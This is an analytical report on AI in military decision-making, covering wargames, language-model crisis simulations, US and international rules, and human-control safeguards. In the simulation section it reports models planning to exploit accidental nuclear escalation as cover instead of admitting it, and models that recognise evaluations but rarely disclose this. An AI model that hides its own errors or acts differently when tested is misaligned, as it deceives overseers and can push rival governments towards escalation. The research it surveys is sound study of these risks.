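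On these figures, drones make each proposed mission about 30 per cent less likely to end in retaliation. That advantage disappears if governments propose drone missions 1.4 times as often as they would crewed ones. The increase could well be larger, because drones are cheap and can watch a coast every day. Approval in a survey is not a probability of government action, so the exact numbers are not reliable. But they do show that a steep fall in the desire for revenge need not make a dispute safer overall.

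Lin-Greenberg recognises the problem and reports another wargame in which drones were the more tempting targets. In a talk summarised in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg described the net effect as more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. Consistent with this, RAND's players concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. In their game, supposedly low-stakes attacks on a cargo ship and some aircraft came just before the attack on the submarine. The chance that someone eventually kills a crew can therefore grow even if each lost drone is met with restraint.

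The American pattern may not hold everywhere. CNAS put the same questions to 656 experts, who answered the retaliation question much as the American public did. It also put them to 263 people in India, who were considerably more willing to retaliate for a lost drone and showed no statistically significant difference between drones and crewed aircraft. CNAS suggests that long experience of clashes with Pakistan may explain this. The Indian respondents were online volunteers in 2016 and did not represent the country's population or its generals. Still, it is worrying that the distinction between drones and crewed aircraft looks weakest in a country with a nuclear-armed neighbour and missile flight times of minutes.

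### "It was a machine error"

If a state's AI causes an attack that its leaders did not want, they can say it was unintended. Whether the attacked state would believe them is one of the most important questions about accidental escalation, but no published experiment seems to have tested it directly on that state's officials.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a standoff with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. The US fleet had a new AI system that could select targets for its ships' defences and, if allowed, fire by itself. Some teams read that the system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, and others read 95 to 99 per cent. Neither this difference nor the quality of the crew's training significantly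 changed the rules that teams recommended for using the system. The result for accuracy would be worrying if it held up, since the less accurate system could be wrong up to three times in ten, but with about 24 teams in each group, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

The script then had the president turn on the system regardless of the players' advice. A destroyer in the network opened fire and killed members of the Chinese maritime militia, a fishing fleet that works with China's armed forces. Some teams learned that China was calling for calm and had pulled its vessels back, others that it was moving to control the air and sea around Taiwan. The teams, playing the side at fault, responded differently depending on which reaction they were told about.

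Teams that chose an aggressive option before the accident had a 94 per cent chance of choosing one afterwards, compared with 65 per cent for teams that first chose a de-escalatory option. Lamparth and colleagues count gathering intelligence and preserving the status quo as aggressive, so an "aggressive" choice was not necessarily warlike.

Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, gives a first-hand account of a Hoover game from autumn 2025 that reversed the roles, with players acting as senior Chinese officers. They had a similar system, which had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. Every group insisted that a person give the final order to fire, but in the script the system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans. US politicians called for revenge, American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Washington moved towards a formal alliance with the island. Keating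 writes that the players kept the human-control requirement however bad the crisis became. Their preference for human control is encouraging, but the game did not test whether the requirement would work, because the designers scripted its failure.

In both games the designers also decided how the injured state would react, including whether its government accepted the other side's explanation. The players' choices therefore show only how officials might behave after their own machine has killed somebody.

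Few surveys have examined whether foreign officials would accept that a strike was an accident. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) studied the attacker's own public, measuring how much blame Americans place on drone operators when a mistake kills civilians. Schwartz and Horowitz offer indirect evidence about officials. They found that members of the British public thought automating nuclear threats made accidental use more likely, but members of Parliament did not. Politicians who do not expect automation to cause more accidents may be slow to accept an accident as the explanation for a strike. This inference is weak because it applies a finding about nuclear threats to conventional strikes, and the sample of legislators may have been too small to reveal a real difference.

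A numerical example illustrates Leys's point that a deliberate attacker could also claim a malfunction. Suppose a government initially puts the chance of an accident at 20 per cent. It assumes that a state whose machine had failed would always admit it, and that a deliberate attacker would claim a machine error half the time. Hearing the claim should then raise its estimate to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33 per cent. If it thinks a deliberate attacker would always make the claim, the estimate stays at 20 per cent. To raise the estimate further, the attacker would have to offer something that is hard to fake or requires a sacrifice, such as the system's logs, a halt to its own flights or compensation. Advertising the automation beforehand, as RAND's players did to show resolve, might make a later claim of error more believable, but it would also give the victim a reason to call the attacker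 reckless.

A direct test of whether officials would believe that a strike was a mistake would not be difficult to design. Researchers could describe the same mistaken strike to officials in several countries and vary only the explanation, the delay before it arrived and the evidence that came with it. Wargames could use a rule from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study in which language models play the leaders. In that study, random accidents occur, and only the side responsible knows that they are accidents. A survey would need roughly 90 people for each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 50 per cent in the share who believe the excuse. It is possible to find 90 British or American officers, but much harder to find 90 Chinese or Pakistani officers who are free to answer honestly, and their answers would be among the most important.

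## Crisis simulations with language models

Language models, programs that write answers to written prompts, are much easier for researchers to use in simulations than Pakistani officers, and can be run through the same crisis hundreds of times. Some decision-support systems (DSS) now also include such models, as Maven does with Claude, so a model that tends to recommend force in a simulation might do the same when it lists options for a commander. Rosen and Anderson-Samways include this tendency among the ways a DSS could fail.

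### Eight nations and a scored list of actions

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which the same model played all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, and repeated this with different models. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ran from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. A separate model then summarised the consequences for the next day.

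The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave each a score of 2^*x* − 4, where *x* is the level. De-escalation scored −2, ordinary business 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear attack 60. They ran five models ten times from each of three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. The table gives the results for the runs that started from peace.

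| Model | Average daily score per nation | Violent actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |

GPT-4-Base lacked the extra training that developers use to make a model follow instructions and avoid harm, so it is a poor guide to models in service. The other models are more troubling than they look from percentages alone. Nuclear attacks made up 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, an average of 1.2 per fortnight in simulations that began at peace. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score rose by more than half in a day, and the researchers found no reliable pattern.

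The evidence for steady escalation toward war is weaker. Escalation scores were higher at the end than at the start, but most of those differences were not statistically significant. GPT-4's score of nearly 10 included no violence. The researchers also gave some nations conflicting goals, so some hostility was part of the design.

### Models beside experts

In the Taiwan game described earlier, Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models stand in for the experts who advised the president. Each model simulated the discussions and choices of 80 six-person teams. The researchers found no significant difference in how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, however, the comparison could miss real differences. The counts also give firing on a ship the same weight as gathering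 intelligence.

All three models ordered crews to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also let the AI weapon pick targets more often. The president's orders were to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding these orders to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to any model. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with each other, so a commander who relied on such a model for dissent would have got little. Lamparth and colleagues expect newer models to simulate disagreement better.

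Models are not always more aggressive than people. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a December 2023 game at George Mason University in which a human council and an AI council played separately against institute staff representing China. The people kept escalating, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. This was a single game, and the institute's staff still doubted the AI's reliability.

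### Nuclear crises in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set newer models against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each model predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

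In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against military forces on the battlefield. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines greatly changed how GPT-5.2 played. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline, and its median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175 to 900 out of 1,000.

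The game's rules explain much of the nuclear use. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game, so escalating was often a good way to win. Payne also concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Even so, the deadline result deserves more attention than the count of nuclear strikes, because armed forces want decision support most when time is short.

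In these games, a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally going one to three steps further than the model had chosen, and only the side responsible was told it was an accident. That side could have explained the accident in its public statement, but in several of Payne's examples the model planned to exploit it instead. Gemini's reasoning was that the rival would now think it reckless and that it could take advantage of this, while Claude's was that its accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Payne selected these examples, so they do not show how often this happened. But a DSS that gave the same advice after a real misfire would discourage the prompt admission that the other government needs.

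### Asking for a recommendation

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named country, a task closer to decision support. Each model answered 9,514 prompts five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models chose from five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

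The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their crisis answers, compared with the 40 per cent expected from random choice. The lowest and highest rates came from two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM respectively. Every model recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, a much more reassuring result than that of Payne's games.

The answers were unstable, though. Only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts got the same answer in all five runs, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five and ten staff officers each ask it the same question, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them will receive that recommendation. An officer who already favours a threat can also ask again if the model doesn't recommend one.

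Advice also depended on the country. Models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this may be sensible, since Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The same group had found a different pattern a year earlier in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), which put 66,473 questions to seven older models. Those models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The two benchmarks measure different things, but a force can't assume that a bias found in one will appear in the other. This matters most when a DSS predicts what a rival will do, because a model that tends to predict nuclear threats from North Korea might make a routine movement there look more alarming.

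### Wording and instructions

Such results may depend on the wording of the question and the list of answers. Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of the list by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them, so the list had distorted the results somewhat but not badly. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. For most of the models, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the randomness in the model's output did.

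Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language a model reasons in can affect how often it recommends a nuclear launch. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of scenario and language. In a scenario where the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and none of the Japanese runs. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave a rate of 37 per cent. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

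This sensitivity is a flaw in the method, but it is also a finding about decision support. Staff officers will word their questions differently, and few will suspect that a harmless-looking instruction could change the recommendation.

Careful instructions might reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the peaceful scenario of Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, running each version ten times. When they told the model to write down ways of de-escalating before it acted, the average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and there were no nuclear attacks. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, almost to zero cut the score by 48 per cent. A short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict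 language models in national security are premature.

Both changes are easy to make and worth trying, but results from one small model are weak evidence for that conclusion. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that conceded everything would have scored best. GPT-3.5's response to the president's orders shows that instructions can backfire. A low temperature makes a model more consistent but does not improve its judgment. Gemini was the most consistent model in the 2026 benchmark and also recommended nuclear use most often. An instruction to de-escalate also won't alert a commander when the system has mistaken a crane for a launcher.

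### From a simulation to a headquarters

Another common objection is that a model playing a leader is not a model advising one. GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its results suggest that the objection is largely right:

| Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Recommending one of five options to a named country | Under 2% of answers |
| Playing a leader in a game of many turns | 64% of its appearances |
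| Advising a country told to win, against a defenceless opponent | 93–100% of runs |

The length of Payne's games accounts for part of the gap. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would choose it at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the goals and rules. But the model in the last row was an adviser, so an advisory role does not guarantee restraint. The objective seems to matter more, and a DSS built to find the fastest way to destroy a target also has a narrow objective. Rivera and colleagues add that commanders who approve a model's advice with little thought effectively leave the model in charge.

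Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank paper, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

Those tests were not crisis simulations, but a crisis between countries called Red and Purple must be easy to recognise as fiction. Touchent presented the task as a game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Nobody knows whether such cues make a model take more risks, because nobody can die in a game, or fewer, because it responds as it would to a safety examiner. The problem could continue in military use, since headquarters take part in far more exercises than wars and a model might treat a real crisis as another exercise.

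OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than the ones in these studies, so nobody should use the results to choose a supplier. But work from both 2024 and 2026 found that models differ from one another and are sensitive to wording. A force could reasonably repeat the tests whenever it changes its model, which is fairly easy with an automated benchmark.

### What a better trial would look like

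None of these simulations tested whether a model could detect a false surveillance report. The models received a written account of the crisis and chose a response, whereas at Minab the account was wrong. The researchers also did not observe what officers did with the recommendations.

Jensen and colleagues call for testing complete systems, with the instructions, documents and tools they have in service, and for studying people working with them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want trials in realistic simulated "military ranges", under time pressure and in situations prone to escalation. A force could combine these ideas by giving trained staff recorded drone and satellite data and planting a few errors, such as a crane labelled as a launcher or a garrison whose nuclear role is missing from the database. Some teams would work with their usual DSS and others without it. Researchers would record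 how many false targets each team approved, how often anyone asked for another image, and whether anyone raised the rival's likely reaction.

Such a trial needs more than a handful of teams. If staff without the DSS approved 5 per cent of the false targets and staff with it approved 15 per cent, researchers would need about 140 independent decisions in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Large exercises could supply that many decisions over a year or two. The US Air Force's DASH trials already compare people with and without software on the same problems, so adding false targets and a rival who responds would be a modest extension.

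## Rules and agreements on human control

The law of war, the oldest of the rules that apply, obliges anyone planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions spelled out this duty in 1977. The United States, India and Pakistan never joined the protocol, but most lawyers think customary law binds them to the same duty. It applies whether the information came from a scout or from software.

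This duty protects the people in the crane but not a launcher that may carry nuclear missiles, which is a lawful target once a war has begun. A commander could follow the law of war and still destroy part of a rival's nuclear deterrent, so any rule against that has to come from national policy or agreements between rivals.

### What the US directive covers

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It binds the department and the US armed forces, though the department's leaders can rewrite it. Its central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

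The text does not define "appropriate". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual US defence authorisation act, cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the phrase does not require a person to control the weapon by hand. A person can meet the requirement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

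The requirements for design and testing are firmer. A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for more input. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before full development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks are exempt from the review. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to fit this exemption, although Patriots shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

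The Directive uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon but specifies that selecting a target means picking a particular object or group, such as one formation of tanks, rather than a type of target. In the invented launcher case, if the general's standing order went straight into a missile that searched for launchers by itself, the missile would be an autonomous weapon and would need the senior review. If a major picks each launcher from a screen, the missile is only semi-autonomous and does not need the review, no matter how little the major knows about the target.

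The Directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the drone off the coast. It also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which on the usual reading include the software that labelled the crane, merged the reports and recommended a strike. But the Directive does cover software that does some of the same work as part of a weapon, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that identify or prioritise targets for an operator.

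It aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. That definition is also awkward for this subject. Minab is hard to classify, because the officers apparently meant to hit that building but did not mean to hit a school.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that policymakers have neglected decision support because it seems to leave judgment to people. They want the Pentagon to extend the Directive to cover it. Under their proposal, a named person in the chain of command would answer for each engagement in which AI generated or recommended the target. Operators would carefully review every such target at each stage, the software would keep readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further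 and treat the whole strike chain as a weapon system.

Some existing rules apply to autonomous surveillance and AI decision support. The law of war and the rules of engagement apply to every strike, and the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which call for traceable and reliable systems, are not limited to weapons. But the principles are very general, and none of these rules seems to require the kind of senior review that most autonomous weapons go through.

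On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defense secretary to update the Directive within 90 days and to review it every year. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the secretary how the Pentagon would limit the risks to troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted commanders' judgment. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treated the update as still pending and argued for tighter definitions. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, or whether any new text covers decision support.

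### What Congress has added

Congress has used the annual defence authorisation acts to monitor the Directive, which a secretary can change without new legislation. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of changing the Directive. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. The act for 2026 adds a requirement to notify Congress in writing within 30 days of any waiver and give the reasons. A secretary cannot change these legal duties, but they only cover reporting to Congress and do not regulate how anyone checks a target.

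Another part of the 2026 act does cover decision support. By June 2027, a team of officials must develop a standard way to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses, covering performance, testing, security and ethical compliance. The Pentagon must then assess every major system by January 2028. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, as is surely true of Maven. Smaller systems might go unassessed, including one that only a missile command's planning staff used. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no minimum performance. They also note that developers release new models many times a year, so the first assessments may describe software that crews have already replaced.

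The drafts for 2027 are more ambitious. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a text that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June, with rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place.

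The House draft would require procedures that identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. It mentions "artificial intelligence-enabled systems" as well as autonomous ones, so it might cover decision support. Any records these procedures produce could also support a government's claim that a strike was a machine error. The draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

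In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put strong limits in the final defense authorization act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill in the text dated 8 December. It includes autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and a plan for reconnaissance formations built around drones, so Congress is encouraging more observation platforms whatever it decides about controlling weapons.

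### Britain, NATO and China

Britain announced in 2022 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It also promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, an internal directive of November 2024, matters more for decision support because it covers AI throughout the Ministry of Defence and makes senior officers responsible for the risks. The directive is binding policy within the ministry but does not have the force of law.

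NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021, including clear human responsibility, traceability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They apply to any military use of AI, so they cover surveillance software and the version of Maven that NATO bought in 2025. The allies have made a political commitment to the principles, but the principles include no test for whether a given system complies.

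China has published nothing as detailed as Directive 3000.09. In a 2021 position paper, it urged states, especially major powers, to use military AI prudently, keep weapons under human control and avoid strategic miscalculation. The following year, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that are lethal, operate without any human control, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and change their behaviour by learning. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all these features. Read strictly, the definition excludes a missile that can be stopped after launch, and it does not cover decision support systems at all.

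### Declarations without signatures

The most relevant text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and nearly 60 states have endorsed. The State Department says it covers decision support and the merging of surveillance data as well as weapons. Endorsing states agree to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and resist automation bias, to test the systems within well-defined uses, and to have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones. However, the Declaration is not legally binding and has no inspections, and China and Russia have not endorsed it.

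As the documents from the summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) have become more specific, the states with the most advanced systems have stopped endorsing them. In The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both backed a short call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a longer "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed a document on human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

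The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. A separate resolution of December 2024 on military AI in general asked governments for their views on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, such as surveillance and decision support, and affirmed that international law applies to these uses. Such resolutions do not bind states, and this one mainly set up further discussion.

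### One word in Geneva

Talks that could lead to a treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, a clear majority first supported negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding text, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law governs the technology.

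Løvold's account of the last night of the talks, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), plainly favours a treaty. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still had states "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, though it no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the delegates had replaced the first with "elaborate" and dropped the second.

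A group of government experts has a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president defended this outcome as a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

Before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* how such an instrument would meet the challenges of algorithmic warfare. Even the rejected protocol would probably have done little about decision support. The UN guidance that Jurist cites defines autonomous weapons much as the Directive does. That definition would cover Leys's imaginary submersible that missed the ceasefire, but not an unarmed drone or a DSS whose recommendation a commander approves, so it would not have applied to the strike at Minab.

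### Rules for rivals who meet at sea

Some agreements between rivals aim only to make dangerous encounters rarer, not to control weapons. The model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of collisions and mock attacks. It is legally binding and now applies to Russia. Ships may not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. A ship watching another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision and must not manoeuvre in a way that endangers the other ship. Naval officers from both sides are supposed to meet every year to review what went wrong.

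CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) credits the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement with making collisions and near misses fewer and less severe. They did not stop entirely, and Soviet warships deliberately "shouldered" American ships in the 1980s. The agreement's wording is also out of date. It defines aircraft as manned and warships as having a crew under naval discipline, so it does not cover uncrewed aircraft such as the Global Hawk.

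The United States and China have a weaker arrangement. In 2014 they signed a memorandum on safe encounters in the air and at sea, and both also accept a multinational code for unplanned encounters between warships. Neither text is legally binding, and Chinese warships have come dangerously close to American ones despite the memorandum. Since 2005, India and Pakistan have had to warn each other of ballistic missile tests, but not of cruise missile tests. The BrahMos that India launched by accident was a cruise missile, and a rule about planned tests would not have covered an accidental launch anyway.

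In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, which would adapt the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to autonomous craft. No states have concluded one. The CNAS report describes large-scale use of autonomous weapons at sea and in the air as practically inevitable, and partly for that reason it recommends more gradual steps. These are amending the US–China agreements to cover uncrewed craft, agreeing on standard signals for such craft, considering zones where armed ones would be banned, and keeping nuclear weapons off all uncrewed craft.

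The report also proposes a way for a craft to signal that its owner has lost control of it. Crewed ships already have a similar signal. A vessel that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require shows two red lights, one above the other. A drone showing an equivalent signal might look less like an attacker if it drifted towards a missile base. But a nervous air-defence crew would know that a government could fake the signal.

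CNAS tested its options in a tabletop exercise of a hypothetical crisis and concluded that the United States could benefit from following such rules even if China refused to. Suppose, for example, that each side's uncrewed craft cause half of the dangerous encounters, and that good rules prevent 60 per cent of those caused by a side that follows them. Encounters would fall by 60 per cent if both sides complied and by 30 per cent if only one did. But a single exercise is weak evidence for the conclusion, and this calculation leaves out how the other side would react. A rival that knows exactly how a drone will give way may harass it more boldly.

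CNAS doubts that any of these measures would have prevented a Russian aircraft from colliding with an MQ-9 in 2023, because a state that wants to break a rule can. Agreements to limit weapons along the border between India and China did not prevent the deadly clashes that began in 2020, although they may be why soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. A broken agreement can also make a crisis worse if the victim uses the breach to justify escalating. CNAS also thinks China regards military hotlines as a reward for good behaviour and so may not answer them when they are most needed.

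All these agreements concern how craft behave, not how a headquarters interprets the information they send back. A drone could keep a safe distance and still send images that lead commanders to mistake a crane for a military target and bomb it.

| Text | Whom it binds | Surveillance craft | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | All armed forces, by law | If their reports lead to an attack | Yes, through the duty to verify targets |
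| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The Pentagon, as policy | Not if unarmed | Only as part of a weapon system |
| US authorisation act for 2026 (model assessments) | The Pentagon, by law | Only widely used AI systems | Yes, if widely used |
| UK directive JSP 936 | The defence ministry, as policy | If they use AI | Yes |
| NATO principles | Allies, politically | If they use AI | Yes |
| Chinese position papers | Nobody | No specific rule | No specific rule |
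| Political Declaration | Endorsing states, politically | If they use AI | Yes |
| REAIM document of 2026 | 35 states, politically | If they use AI | Yes |
| UN resolution of 2024 | Nobody | If they use AI | Yes |
| Geneva mandate of 2026 | Nobody yet | No | No |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | The United States and Russia, by law | Only crewed craft | No |
| US–China memorandum | Both, politically | Not written for uncrewed craft | No |

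The law of war is the only entry in the table that both legally binds two rivals and covers decision support. National rules on decision support systems can still reduce mistakes, but a rival has no right to check whether anyone follows them.

### The nuclear pledge and its missing counterpart

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, so either government could abandon it, and neither can verify that the other is complying. It also required little concession, since neither government seems to have wanted software to make that decision. Still, it was the first time the two countries' leaders had affirmed this together, and officials on both sides can cite it if a future proposal conflicts with it.

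The statement covers only the decision, so it would allow a leader to decide based on a false report from a machine. Britain, France and the United States had made a broader promise in 2022 to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" extends the promise to decision support. Congress's narrower draft for 2027 would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but, as the Arms Control Association notes, omits a proposed ban on using AI to pick nuclear targets.

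Rival nuclear powers seem to have made no similar public pledge about conventional strikes with strategic effect, such as those on early-warning radars or on launchers that may carry nuclear warheads. No two of them have promised each other that a person who knows what is at stake will decide whether to launch such a strike. After Minab, a promise of human control alone would not add much. A useful pledge would have to cover what that person knows about the target's nuclear role.

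Governments have protected some strategic sites and observation platforms by treaty. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, including in January 2026, after their fighting in May 2025. The lists cover places such as reactors and enrichment plants, but not missile bases. Until it expired in February 2026, the New START treaty barred Russia and the United States from interfering with the satellites and other technical means the other used to verify compliance.

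These treaties worked because reactors do not move and because both sides wanted verification. No government would put the location of a mobile launcher on a list, so a pledge about launchers would have to cover how the attacker approves strikes. Two rivals could each promise that only a national leader may approve a conventional strike on any type of launcher that can carry nuclear weapons. This would slow strikes in a war, and neither side could check that the other kept its word. But staff on both sides would have to establish what a launcher might be carrying before they recommended a strike on it.

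## Which human-control requirements would stop which failure

Each human-control requirement guards a particular step in the strike chain and misses errors that enter elsewhere. For example, the launch lock that stops the major does not protect the people in the crane. Few requirements have been properly tested on conventional strikes, so most of the evidence comes from past accidents, arithmetic and hospitals, where software has warned and blocked doctors for years.

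### A gap between the sensor and the weapon

The simplest barrier is to run the surveillance software and the DSS on one network and send the missile battery its orders over another, with no connection between them. A person then has to read the target's position off one screen and type it into the other system. Klare and Liang of the Arms Control Association propose a "firebreak" of this kind for nuclear forces, between the systems that warn of an attack and those that authorise a launch. They don't extend it to conventional strikes, but it would work in the same way there.

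The barrier almost rules out a strike with no human decision, because a software fault cannot send a firing command when no link connects the software to the weapon. It also slows an exchange between two automated forces, at least on one side. It does not protect against a false report. If the system reports a crane as a target, a person who copies the coordinates correctly will still aim a missile at the crane.

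Copying also adds errors. A wrong digit in the third decimal place of a latitude moves the aim point by between about 110 metres and a kilometre, and the Chinese embassy in Belgrade stood only 300 metres from the intended target. Two people could enter the position separately, and the battery could be set to reject any order where their entries differ. This would add perhaps a minute. A bigger obstacle is that industry is moving towards software that sends targets straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, which will make a force that types by hand look slow.

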